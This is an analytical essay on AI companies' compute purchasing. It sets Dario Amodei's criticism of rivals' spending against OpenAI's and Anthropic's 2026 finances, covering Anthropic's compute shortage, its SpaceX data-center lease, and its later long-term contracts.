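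The share of compute that went to research in 2026 is harder to work out because, as Strauss and O'Reilly complain, Anthropic's prospectus doesn't disclose how much work its models did for customers or how much of its contracted capacity was in use. If each dollar spent on inference brought in $3, as in Amodei's example, research's share would have been about 31% in the second quarter and 43% in the third, down from 60% in 2025. At $2.50, it would have been 17% and 31%. On either assumption, customers were taking compute away from research, which is what Amodei said would happen to a company that had underestimated demand.

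Amodei's example leaves out costs other than compute. Anthropic's accounts show that in the second quarter these came to about $5 billion, or 43% of its revenue, including salaries and shares for its staff. If the company in his example had other costs in the same proportion, they would come to about $65 billion, and its $50 billion profit would become a $15 billion loss. Salaries should take a smaller share of revenue as a company grows, but until they do, an AI company needs a higher margin or a smaller research share than in Amodei's example to make a profit.

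## The remark about companies that have not "written down the spreadsheet"

Patel introduced his question about compute by recalling that two months earlier Amodei had called Anthropic's buying more responsible than its competitors'. Amodei said that Anthropic was probably spending "somewhat less than some of the other players", but that he had not been talking about the amount. He cared whether a company had thought about its purchases or was just announcing $100 billion here and $100 billion there. He had the impression that "some of the other companies have not written down the spreadsheet" and didn't really understand their risks, and he said they were "just doing stuff because it sounds cool".

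Amodei did not name OpenAI or any other company. The Decoder called the comment "a likely jab at OpenAI". The newsletter Key Context, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, also took OpenAI to be the target. They are probably right, judging mainly by what Amodei had said in December.

### The DealBook interview of December 2025

Andrew Ross Sorkin of the New York Times interviewed Amodei on stage at the DealBook Summit on 3 December 2025. According to Sources, Amodei said that "there are some players who are YOLOing", slang for gambling recklessly, from "you only live once". He described a person who "just likes big numbers" and so takes too much risk. The exchange followed a discussion of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's spending plans. When Sorkin pressed for a name, Amodei replied, "That's a question I'm not going to answer," The Decoder reported.

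He gave some broad hints, though. He said Anthropic didn't "have to do any code reds" in a week when OpenAI's "code red", an internal emergency over competition from Google, was in the news. He also contrasted Anthropic with companies that sell mainly to consumers. Google also sells mainly to consumers, but it has large profits from other businesses to fall back on. Amodei spoke of "players" in the plural, so he may have had others in mind too.

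He was more careful about circular deals, in which a chip supplier invests in an AI company that spends the money on the supplier's chips. Anthropic had made some of these deals on a smaller scale, and he saw nothing wrong with them in principle. He objected to accumulating them until a company needs to make $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028.

In December, Amodei accused some companies of taking too much risk. In February he said they hadn't worked out what the risk was, which is a harsher claim and harder for an outsider to verify.

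### Three different accusations

The remark could mean that a company's commitments are too large, that they are a poor fit for its business, or that it made them without doing the calculations. The last is a separate criticism, because a company can calculate carefully and still commit too much, or skip the calculations and get lucky.

Showing that a company's commitments are too large would require comparing the payments it can't escape with the money it would have in a bad year. Whether the commitments suit the business depends on how steady its revenue is and how much is left after serving customers. The claim that nobody did the sums is about what happened inside the company, so settling it would require the company's forecasts or an account from people who had seen them.

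Amodei's reasons for thinking Anthropic was safer mostly concern the kind of business it runs. He said Anthropic could rely more on its revenue because businesses are less fickle customers than consumers, and that its better margins gave it more room for error. He offered no evidence about whether other companies had done these calculations. He was an early employee of OpenAI but had left by the time Anthropic started in 2021, so he had no inside view of the deals OpenAI made in 2025.

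Amodei also stood to gain from the comparison. Anthropic had announced its $30 billion funding round the day before the interview came out, and OpenAI was trying to raise more than $100 billion the same month. Either company could strengthen its pitch to investors by claiming that it was prudent and its main rival was not. The same caution applies to what OpenAI said about Anthropic.

### Altman's case for buying more

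In 2025, OpenAI announced more than 30 gigawatts of computing capacity with Nvidia, Broadcom, Oracle and AMD. In a post on X on 6 November, Altman put the company's plans at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. He expected OpenAI to end 2025 with an annualized revenue run rate of just over $20 billion.

Altman argued in his defence that data centers take years to build and that OpenAI was already so short of compute that it was limiting customers' usage and holding back new features and models. The Decoder's *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025) quotes his conclusion that the risk of having too little compute was "more significant and more likely than the risk of having too much". He expected revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. According to the technology site CIOL (2025), he planned to get there through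 business contracts, consumer devices, robotics and selling computing capacity, and he acknowledged that OpenAI might need to raise more equity or debt.

Altman and Amodei agree that a company has to order compute early and that buying too much or too little is costly. In September, Altman said that "people will get burned on overinvesting and people also get burned on underinvesting", according to Newsio (2025). They disagree about which mistake is more likely and which is worse. Altman had good evidence that underinvesting was more likely, since customers were already asking for more than OpenAI could supply. But a shortage in 2025 is weak evidence of demand in 2030, when most of the bills would arrive.

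His answer on bankruptcy was that OpenAI would have to accept it. "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," he wrote, and other companies would go on serving customers. He was addressing taxpayers' worries about a bailout, and his answer to them is reasonable. But it doesn't help OpenAI's shareholders, and Amodei was arguing from their side of the problem.

### OpenAI's changing targets

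A week after Amodei's interview appeared, OpenAI was telling investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030 (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). This looked like a big retreat. In July the figure reportedly rose to $750 billion (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*). A presentation OpenAI prepared that month gave a total of $856 billion, according to a Financial Times report (cited in Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The last column below divides each total evenly over the years it covers.

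| When | Planned spending | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | eight years | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | $600 billion | 2026–2030 | $120 billion |
| July 2026, press reports | $750 billion | 2026–2030 | $150 billion |
| July 2026, presentation | $856 billion | 2026–2030 | $171 billion |

Most of the reduction in planned spending came from counting fewer years, and by July the yearly average was almost back to its original level. The latest plan may be the largest for the years it covers, because spending rises over time and the first five years of the eight-year plan would have averaged less than $175 billion. But Stan warns that the $856 billion covers "infrastructure" as well as computing power, so part of the increase may come from a broader definition.

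OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment on 27 February, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. In April, OpenAI sent investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", which Key Context obtained. Altman's post had defended large compute purchases as a way to keep up with demand, but the memo presented them as an advantage over Anthropic in particular.

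| End of year | OpenAI | Anthropic, as OpenAI estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | – |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | – |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.4 gigawatts |
| 2026 | – | 3–4 gigawatts |
| 2027 | – | 7–8 gigawatts |

OpenAI wrote in the memo that it was planning 30 gigawatts by 2030 and had already identified more than eight. A person familiar with the plans told Key Context that OpenAI could see where another 14 would come from. OpenAI argued that compute was now "a product constraint" because a company without enough of it would have to ration customers' access and delay products, while OpenAI could be generous with developers and the hundreds of millions of people who use its tools. Key Context agreed, complained that Claude often went down, and concluded that Altman had probably been right and Amodei wrong.

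The memo's figure of 3–4 gigawatts for Anthropic at the end of 2026 soon looked too low, as Dylan Patel forecast more than five in August. Even for 2025, the memo puts Anthropic's capacity at almost three-quarters of OpenAI's, so Amodei's "somewhat less" fairly described what the two companies had, but it understated the gap in what they had announced, which was about three to one.

### OpenAI's finances in late 2026

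OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times the figure a year earlier. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) compares these results with Anthropic's. The adjusted margins exclude some costs, mainly stock-based pay. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports the $13.5 billion loss, which includes those costs.

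| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth over the second quarter | almost 50% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating margin | –109% | 15% |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |

The revenue figures aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic counts everything its cloud partners sell on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of its partners' sales. The difference may be large. In October, OpenAI gave its run rate as about $50 billion, a month after investors had heard a figure of about $70 billion. Axios reported that the higher figure had counted partner sales in full, as Anthropic does. If so, the two companies had about the same run rate at the end of September, when Anthropic's was roughly $71 billion. Counting partner sales differently would not remove OpenAI's losses.

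Growth then stopped, at least for a while. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, writes that OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, some 20% below its internal target. She also cites reports that OpenAI would use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than it had expected, and that it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round after lowering the amount and the valuation. OpenAI told Fortune that it was growing rapidly, its advertising business was expanding fast and sales to businesses had doubled in the third quarter. A person familiar with its accounts said it had $130 billion on its balance sheet.

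### Whether the commitments are too large

At $45 billion a year, $130 billion would last almost three years, so OpenAI was in no immediate danger. But the July presentation forecast that OpenAI would use up $278 billion of cash between 2026 and 2030. Subtracting $45 billion for 2026 leaves $233 billion, which is about $100 billion more than OpenAI has. It would therefore have to raise another $100 billion or so even if everything went to plan.

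The same presentation shows revenue growing from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or 77% a year at a steady rate. Amodei worried about a one-year delay. If revenue stayed flat in 2027 and then grew at that rate, OpenAI would take in about $310 billion less by the end of 2030, more than twice the cash it holds. It could make up some of this by cancelling or postponing orders, but how much is unclear because OpenAI is a private company and hasn't published the terms of its contracts.

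On the other hand, 2026 went close to plan. If the fourth quarter brings in $12.5 billion, as a run rate of $50 billion implies, the year's revenue will be about $35 billion, only slightly below the July forecast. To stay on the steady path, OpenAI would need roughly $64 billion in 2027, about 27% more than its November run rate. That seems possible for a company whose sales rose by half in one quarter.

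There is good evidence that OpenAI's plan would fail after a one-year delay without a great deal of new money, but much weaker evidence that the delay will happen. Whether that makes the commitments "too large" depends on how readily investors would fund another year. They invested $110 billion in February but were reluctant to invest $20 billion by December.

### Whether they suit OpenAI's business

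Amodei was right about margins, since OpenAI's gross margin in 2025 was lower than Anthropic's, partly because OpenAI serves a very large number of free users. Advertising is supposed to bring in revenue from those users, and it had reached a run rate of $3 billion by December, about 6% of OpenAI's total.

His point about fickle consumers is less convincing. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that businesses now provided most of its revenue. When growth stopped that autumn, neither individuals nor businesses had increased their spending as much as OpenAI hoped, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026). The report mainly attributed this to a poorly received model, which could hurt a company with any kind of customer. Many of Anthropic's business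 customers aren't locked in either.

Free users can help a company that has misjudged demand. OpenAI can limit their use when compute is short, losing little revenue, and let them use more when it has too much, hoping that some will subscribe or look at advertisements. Anthropic has fewer users whose access it can limit without losing much revenue. Free users help more with a shortage than with a surplus, though, because their extra use brings in little cash at first.

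Altman's plan for 2030 also relied on businesses that barely existed when he announced it, including consumer devices and robotics. Long contracts suit a company with established sales better than one counting on products it hasn't launched, and this seems a better version of Amodei's accusation.

### Whether anybody did the sums

Taken literally, the spreadsheet remark is almost certainly false of OpenAI, which forecasts its revenue and spending. Reuters reported that the company took in $13 billion of revenue in 2025 against a forecast of $10 billion, and spent $8 billion against a target of $9 billion. The $8 billion must be a narrow measure, probably cash used up, because *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) puts the year's total spending at $34 billion. In May 2026, OpenAI projected that it would use up about $305 billion of cash by 2030, and by July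 it had revised this to $278 billion.

The published numbers are also reasonably consistent. If OpenAI's capacity grows by a constant percentage each year, from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 30 at the end of 2030, it will use about 51 gigawatt-years of compute over that period, the equivalent of one gigawatt running for 51 years. At Amodei's price of $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, that costs $510–760 billion. OpenAI's targets of $600 billion and $750 billion both fall in that range.

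Amodei presumably meant, less literally, that the people announcing the deals hadn't let the calculation restrain them. Some evidence supports this. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman told Stanford students that year that there was probably "some more business-minded person than me" at OpenAI worrying about its spending, but that he didn't really worry. OpenAI's public total also fell from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion in about three months. Even allowing for the shorter period the new total covers, a careful estimate of demand shouldn't usually change so much that quickly. Rochefort (2026) reports in *OpenAI flambe* that the rising budget was also causing unease inside the company by July.

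None of this shows that OpenAI misunderstood its risks. Altman compared the danger of too much compute with the danger of too little, and he said that OpenAI might be wrong. But he gave no odds and never said what OpenAI would do if revenue came a year late. Amodei at least stated a rule, that Anthropic should be able to pay its bills even in the 10th percentile scenario. OpenAI hasn't published a similar rule, if it has one.

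### When a competitor buys more

Patel's best argument about OpenAI, or any other big spender, was that a competitor's $1 trillion order was itself a reason for Anthropic to buy more compute, whether or not the competitor had been careful. Amodei answered that the competitor might go bankrupt first.

In a simple model, a rival orders so much compute that it goes bankrupt if demand arrives late. A careful company that orders less loses a share *d* of its value to the rival if demand arrives on time, and keeps all of its value if demand is late. A company that matches the rival's order keeps all of its value if demand arrives on time, and loses all of it if demand is late. Matching is then the better choice only if the probability of demand arriving on time is greater than 1/(1 + *d*).

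| Share of its value a careful company loses if the rival's bet pays off | Chance of demand arriving on time needed to justify matching |
|---|---|
| 25% | 80% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 75% | 57% |
| 100% | 50% |

Amodei gives roughly even odds of powerful AI within three years and expects the revenue to come later still. Those estimates would make matching a trillion-dollar order a bad bet even if the winner took the whole market. Someone as sure about demand as Altman sounds could reasonably match the order if a company that fell behind would lose half its value.

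The model favors Amodei in one respect, because it includes only the options of matching a rival's whole order or ignoring it. A company could respond to a rival's trillion-dollar order by raising its own from $300 billion to $400 billion, which would add less risk than matching it and might protect much of the company's position. Patel's argument is more persuasive for an increase of that size.

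Patel was also assuming that more compute produces a better model or a better service, and that the lead lasts long enough to be worth something. OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives reason to doubt this. It had more compute than Anthropic at the start of the year, yet Anthropic passed it in quarterly revenue in the second quarter. OpenAI's growth then stopped in the autumn because customers didn't like one of its models, and compute didn't make up for that. Compute may have helped in the third quarter, when OpenAI cut its prices sharply and sales rose by half, because a company needs capacity to serve the extra customers that lower prices attract.

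Amodei's reply depends on the rival failing early, before its lead has done lasting damage, and on nobody rescuing it. Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, but ten days earlier OpenAI had written to the White House asking for loans and loan guarantees to expand industrial capacity. Altman said these were meant for the whole sector. OpenAI's suppliers are a likelier source of help. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no debt and only $46 million of capital spending in a quarter, because its partners build and finance the data centers. If OpenAI couldn't pay in full, many of these partners would probably accept lower or later payments rather than look for a new tenant in a slump.

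Even if OpenAI did go bankrupt, the data centers would still exist. Google or Microsoft could take them over at a low price and become a stronger competitor than OpenAI had been. Anthropic could take some of them too, if it had the cash. But it shares suppliers and investors with OpenAI, including Nvidia and Amazon, and they might become much less willing to finance any AI company. Anthropic would then have trouble paying for its own compute, even though Amodei had been right about OpenAI.

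## What buying too little cost Anthropic in 2026

By spring, Anthropic had too little compute, though in February Amodei had been worried about companies buying too much. He had accepted the risk of a shortage when he told Patel that Anthropic was not buying enough for another full year of tenfold growth, and demand then grew much faster than that.

### Rationing and outages

In April, Anthropic said demand for Claude had caused "inevitable strain on our infrastructure" and hurt reliability and performance, particularly at peak hours, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic lowered subscribers' five-hour usage limits at busy times to avoid overwhelming its servers. Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reported that Anthropic's core services had recently been running about 99.1% of the time. At that rate, they would be down for almost 80 hours a year, compared with about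 five minutes at the industry's ideal of 99.999%.

On 6 May, Anthropic announced that it would rent a data center from SpaceX, and it loosened its usage limits the same day. It doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on paid plans, stopped lowering them at peak hours for individual subscribers, and raised the limits for developers who build Claude into their own software. Anthropic credited the SpaceX deal and its other recent compute deals for all three changes, so a shortage of compute had clearly been holding usage down.

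Some complaints that spring had causes other than a lack of compute. VentureBeat reports that three bugs had been making Claude Code worse since 4 March, and that Anthropic's internal tests had missed them. Anthropic also kept its Mythos model from general release, but it did so because Mythos could find and exploit software flaws, according to traeai's *A Conversation with Dario and Daniela Amodei*.

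### What Amodei meant by 80-fold growth

Amodei explained the shortage at Code with Claude, Anthropic's developer conference in San Francisco, on the day of the SpaceX announcement. CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth* quotes him as saying that Anthropic had planned for "anything from it only grows a little to it grows 10x". In the first quarter, he said, it had seen "80x growth per year in revenue and usage" on an annualized basis, and this was why it had "difficulties with compute".

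The 80-fold figure is an annualized rate, meaning the growth over a year if every quarter matched the first. Revenue that triples every quarter grows 81-fold in a year, so Amodei was saying that Anthropic had roughly tripled in three months. Its run rates support this, since tripling from $9 billion at the end of 2025 gives $27 billion at the end of March, and Anthropic announced more than $30 billion on 6 April.

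First-quarter revenue of $4.7 billion was at most about 19 times what it had been a year before, because Anthropic's run rate was already $1 billion at the end of 2024, or $250 million a quarter. Some reports, including one in Digital Today, wrongly said that revenue and usage had grown 80-fold from a year earlier.

Anthropic's run rate at the end of March was roughly 70% above the top of its planning range, so demand was not eight times what the company had planned for. The top of that range was growth of tenfold a year, which multiplies revenue by about 1.8 in the first quarter and would have put the run rate at about $16 billion. The table compares later run rates with the same tenfold path, treating the May figure as an end-of-month figure.

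| Date in 2026 | Actual run rate | Run rate at tenfold growth | Actual above tenfold path by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | $14 billion | $12 billion | 19% |
| 6 April | $30 billion | $16 billion | 82% |
| May | $47 billion | $23 billion | 101% |
| End of July | $65 billion | $34 billion | 90% |
| 30 September | $71 billion | $50 billion | 41% |
| 31 October | $81 billion | $61 billion | 32% |

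By late May, Anthropic was selling about twice as much as its most optimistic plan had allowed for. Those sales include only the demand it could serve, so total demand was higher.

### Renting a competitor's data center

Most of the compute Anthropic had ordered was not due until late 2026 or 2027. Amazon was to provide nearly a gigawatt by the end of 2026, and Google and the chip company Broadcom were to start delivering another five gigawatts in 2027. So Anthropic needed chips that were already installed but not in use.

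SpaceX had compute available through xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of Claude's competitor Grok, which it had acquired in February. Anthropic agreed to lease all of Colossus 1, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, which would give it more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of capacity within a month. Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" earlier in the year, but said he was comfortable with the lease after meeting Anthropic's staff. He also said xAI had already moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2.

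xAI had spare chips because it had made the mistake Amodei was trying to avoid. An analyst at the research firm PitchBook said that Colossus 1 had capacity "that Grok's user base never grew into", according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Axios also cites a report that xAI was getting only 11% of the potential out of its chips, though it was unclear how much of this came from low demand. Wccftech mentions talk that xAI had trouble training Grok on Colossus 1's mixture of different chips.

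On 20 May, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month under the agreement through May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months, for a total of nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). By the end of September, the agreement's maximum value had reached $84.5 billion, according to a Reuters report summarised by IT之家 (*Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除*, 2026). *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares SpaceX's June terms with those in Anthropic's October prospectus.

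| | June | October |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion, expected from December |
| Maximum total | about $45 billion | $120.5 billion |
| Earliest notice to cancel | after three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days |

Either side can give notice, which protects Anthropic if demand falls, but SpaceX could also take the chips back in the spring of 2027, when Anthropic might still need them. Musk said in May that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's". SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily find other customers for the capacity because leading AI companies were short of compute. It was probably right, since even Google, which supplies Anthropic with compute, had agreed to rent capacity from SpaceX for $920 million a month starting in October.

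By June, Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month to rent about 325,000 chips. If they all use as much power as those in Colossus 1, that is about 0.44 gigawatts at $34 billion per gigawatt per year, compared with the $10–15 billion Amodei gave as the usual price. Newer chips draw more power, which would lower the $34 billion somewhat, but Anthropic was probably still paying at least twice the usual price.

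### The operating loss in the third quarter

Anthropic published its third-quarter accounts on 2 November, in an amended prospectus. The first-quarter loss in the table is the half-year result minus the second-quarter result, both from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Cape Fear Advisors calculated the compute cost per dollar of revenue.

| Quarter of 2026 | Operating profit or loss | As a share of revenue | Compute cost per dollar of revenue |
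|---|---|---|---|
| First | –$1,667 million | –35% | – |
| Second | $974 million | 8% | 48 cents |
| Third | –$567 million | –3% | 58 cents |

Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to two things. It had spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, which cost "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It had also recorded $2.0 billion of charges for a program that matches its employees' charitable donations. (Anthropic's net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on its convertible notes and had nothing to do with running the business.)

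Short-term compute made up just over half of Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute bill for the quarter. Much of it probably came from SpaceX, which received $5.03 billion from its largest customer that quarter. SpaceX didn't name the customer, but Bloomberg reported that it was Anthropic.

The $5.0 billion is the full price of this compute, and only part of it was the extra cost of renting at short notice. If short-term compute cost twice as much as long-term compute, ordering the same capacity in advance would have saved Anthropic $2.5 billion and turned its operating loss into a $1.9 billion profit. A price difference of 13% would have been enough to account for the loss.

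The donation charge could also account for the loss by itself. Without it, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. In July, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, had forecast a profit of roughly that size. Price cuts and discounts came to about $600 million, slightly more than the loss. The compute shortage is therefore one of at least three causes that could each account for the loss.

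The fall in Anthropic's adjusted operating margin from 19% to 15% is better evidence of the shortage's cost, because that margin excludes donation charges and stock-based pay. Anthropic blamed the fall mainly on short-term compute. Nolan reports that adjusted profit still rose slightly in dollars because revenue grew so much.

Short-term compute will be a larger expense for Anthropic in 2027. From December, it expects to owe SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as it spent on all compute from July to September. That would be 46% of its revenue at October's run rate. Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own data centers open.

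### When underestimating demand stops being profitable

Anthropic's second-quarter results fit Amodei's rule that an AI company makes a profit when it underestimates demand. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* says that Anthropic had reportedly projected $10.9 billion of revenue and an operating profit of $559 million. Revenue was about $655 million higher than projected and operating profit was $415 million higher, so about 63 cents of each extra dollar of revenue became profit. Anthropic had also warned investors that later quarters might not be profitable because of upcoming compute bills.

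Amodei's example assumes that a company can't get more compute until the next year, but Anthropic found that it could by paying a high price. Suppose the company in his example buys $100 billion of compute, plans to use half of it for training, and expects a $50 billion profit. Demand then turns out to be $240 billion instead of $150 billion. Serving that demand takes $80 billion of compute, and the company can rent more only at double the usual price.

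| What the company does | Compute bill | Training compute, at usual prices | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes compute from training | $100 billion | $20 billion | $140 billion |
| Rents enough to keep its planned training | $160 billion | $50 billion | $80 billion |
| Rents enough to use half its compute for training | $220 billion | $80 billion | $20 billion |

Renting compute to serve customers still raises profit at double the usual price, because each $2 of rent brings in $3 of revenue. The company does worse than it expected only if it also pays the higher price to expand its training. If it had foreseen the demand and ordered $160 billion of compute at the usual price, it could have done all that training and still made $80 billion in profit.

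Amodei's rule holds if a company serves the unexpected customers and accepts slower research, but it can fail if the company won't slow its research, a natural choice when competitors are training their next models. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how it divided the rented chips between customers and research, so outsiders can't tell how much that choice explains its thinner margin.

### Whether Anthropic should have bought more

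With hindsight, Anthropic would have gained from ordering more compute. It rented capacity from a competitor at a high price and rationed its customers' usage, yet still sold more than its best-case plan allowed for. Anthropic says AI will transform the economy, but it had underestimated demand for its own AI, which looks like the underinvestment Patel had complained of.

But Anthropic would have had to order compute for the spring of 2026 in 2024 or 2025, well before Patel asked his question. At the start of 2025 its revenue run rate was $1 billion, and another gigawatt would have cost $12 billion a year, twelve times as much. By September 2025 the run rate had passed $5 billion, but the gigawatt would still have cost more than twice that. The order would have paid off, but only because growth then beat the tenfold pace that Anthropic had treated as its best case, so it is hard to call the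 company timid for not placing it.

The shortage also left Anthropic far from bankruptcy. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about 260 times its operating loss for the quarter. Amodei had described roughly this trade to Patel, in which Anthropic risked having too little compute to avoid risking bankruptcy.

Anthropic suffered less from buying too little partly because xAI had been less careful. If every AI company had followed Amodei's rule, Anthropic would have had no idle data center in Memphis to rent. OpenAI similarly took over capacity originally meant for Musk in 2024, according to Axios. The SpaceX deal also weakens Amodei's claim that no hedge could save a company that overbought. Musk's companies had bought more than they needed and rented out the excess at a very good price, although they did so during a shortage,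 not the industry-wide slump that Amodei feared.

A company that can rent compute at short notice can also sensibly order less in advance. In the newsvendor model with Amodei's rough figures, a company loses $2 of profit for each dollar of compute it is short. If it can rent the shortfall, it loses only the premium it pays for renting. The table shows how this changes the best order, ignoring bankruptcy, and what the same premium would have cost Anthropic in the third quarter.

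| How much more short-term compute costs | Percentile of demand to order for | Extra cost to Anthropic in the third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20th | $1.0 billion |
| 50% | 33rd | $1.7 billion |
| 100% | 50th | $2.5 billion |
| 200% | 67th | $3.3 billion |

If short-term compute is only 50% more expensive, it makes sense for a company to order well below its median forecast even if it has no fear of bankruptcy, and Amodei's caution looks like normal business sense. If short-term compute costs three times as much, renting it is no better than losing the customer. SpaceX's price seems to have been between two and three times Amodei's usual figure, which supports ordering for the median or a little above it. His 10th percentile rule permits an order that large only if the company has good margins or plenty of cash, and in 2025 Anthropic had less of both than it has now.

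### Lost sales and the price of compute in early 2026

Nobody has published an estimate of the sales Anthropic lost, and complaints about usage limits are a poor way to estimate them. Subscribers pay a fixed fee, so limiting their usage cost Anthropic nothing in revenue unless they cancelled or decided not to upgrade. Limits on developers who pay by usage reduced its revenue immediately.

As a rough calculation, suppose Anthropic had had an extra gigawatt from the start of 2026 at $12 billion a year. By the end of September it would have paid $9 billion. The gigawatt would probably have replaced all of the third quarter's short-term compute, saving $5.0 billion, and some of the second quarter's. To cover the remaining $4 billion or less, Anthropic would have needed at most 12% more revenue than the $33 billion it took in over those nine months. It could easily have turned away that much business,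 because it was growing so fast and customers were hitting their limits every day.

A shortage of compute isn't the only possible explanation for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter. Mowshowitz thinks its models had fallen behind in practical quality. He says people disliked several versions of Claude Opus, Anthropic's rules on keeping customers' data hurt its Fable model, and a rival model from OpenAI was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. More compute wouldn't have fixed most of this, unless Anthropic's models were weaker because serving customers had taken chips away from research. In that case, the shortage harmed Anthropic more than its accounts show.

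The price of spare capacity in early 2026 affects whether Anthropic should have rented more compute in the three months between the interview and the SpaceX deal. Amodei's bankruptcy argument applies to contracts that last for years, not to compute that a company can soon give back. At SpaceX's original price, three months of Colossus capacity would have cost $3.75 billion, an eighth of what Anthropic had raised in February. Anthropic may not have been able to rent it then, because Musk was still attacking the company in public. But if other owners had spare chips that winter at less than three times the usual price, Anthropic should have rented them as soon as it saw January's sales.

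## What Anthropic had committed to spend by November 2026

Anthropic got through the summer of 2026 by renting SpaceX's chips, but at a price it didn't want to pay for long. It signed long-term contracts for 2027 and later years. In February, Amodei had defended the company's caution to Patel, but by November it had promised to spend about $900 billion.

### The April agreements with Google, Broadcom and Amazon

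On 6 April, Anthropic announced that it would get "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom, starting in 2027. Krishna Rao, the finance chief, called the deal part of a "disciplined approach" and the company's "most significant compute commitment to date". Broadcom said in a securities filing the same day that it would supply about 3.5 gigawatts, which Tom's Hardware notes was on top of the gigawatt already due from Google in 2026. CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* quotes Broadcom's warning that Anthropic's use of the new capacity depended on its "continued commercial success", which suggests that Broadcom, like Amodei, was considering the risk of a missed forecast.

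Two weeks later, Anthropic (2026) committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud, for up to five gigawatts of capacity. Amazon, which had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic, immediately invested another $5 billion and may add up to $20 billion more. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) called the deal a sign that Anthropic was ready to spend heavily on the advantage that OpenAI had been promoting to investors.

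At Amodei's price of $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, Anthropic would have to spend several times the minimum it announced, $100 billion over ten years, to use all five gigawatts from Amazon. Five gigawatts would cost $50–75 billion a year, so $100 billion would last two years at most. Spread over ten years, it would pay for one gigawatt or a little less, which is about what Amazon promised to have running by the end of 2026. Amazon says its own AI chips are much cheaper than the alternatives, but they are surely not five times cheaper. According to Amazon, the money also has to cover tens of millions of cores of its general-purpose Graviton processors.

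The Amazon agreement and Broadcom's part of the Google agreement together cover up to 8.5 gigawatts, six times the capacity OpenAI thought Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic also began to arrange dedicated data centers under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct. Partners build and run a site for Anthropic alone, and Anthropic leases the chips separately, whereas a cloud company rents out the building, power and chips together. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) quotes the plan's aim from the October prospectus, which is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator [AI chip] investments". The first of these sites opened in 2026.

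Committing to the site first and the chips later is a sensible response to Amodei's forecasting problem. Land, power and buildings take the longest to arrange, while the chips cost more and lose value faster. If the chips are $35 billion of the $50 billion it takes to build a gigawatt of capacity, a company that orders only the site two years ahead commits $15 billion and can decide about the other $35 billion when it knows much more about demand. The drawback is that chips may be scarce or expensive by then.

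Other investors put up most of the money. In August, Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus Infrastructure, a new business that will develop data centers and lease them to Anthropic. Macquarie-run funds and GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, will own the business and provide most of the equity for each project. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. A developer can borrow from a bank against such a lease, so the construction depends on Anthropic's promise to pay the rent.

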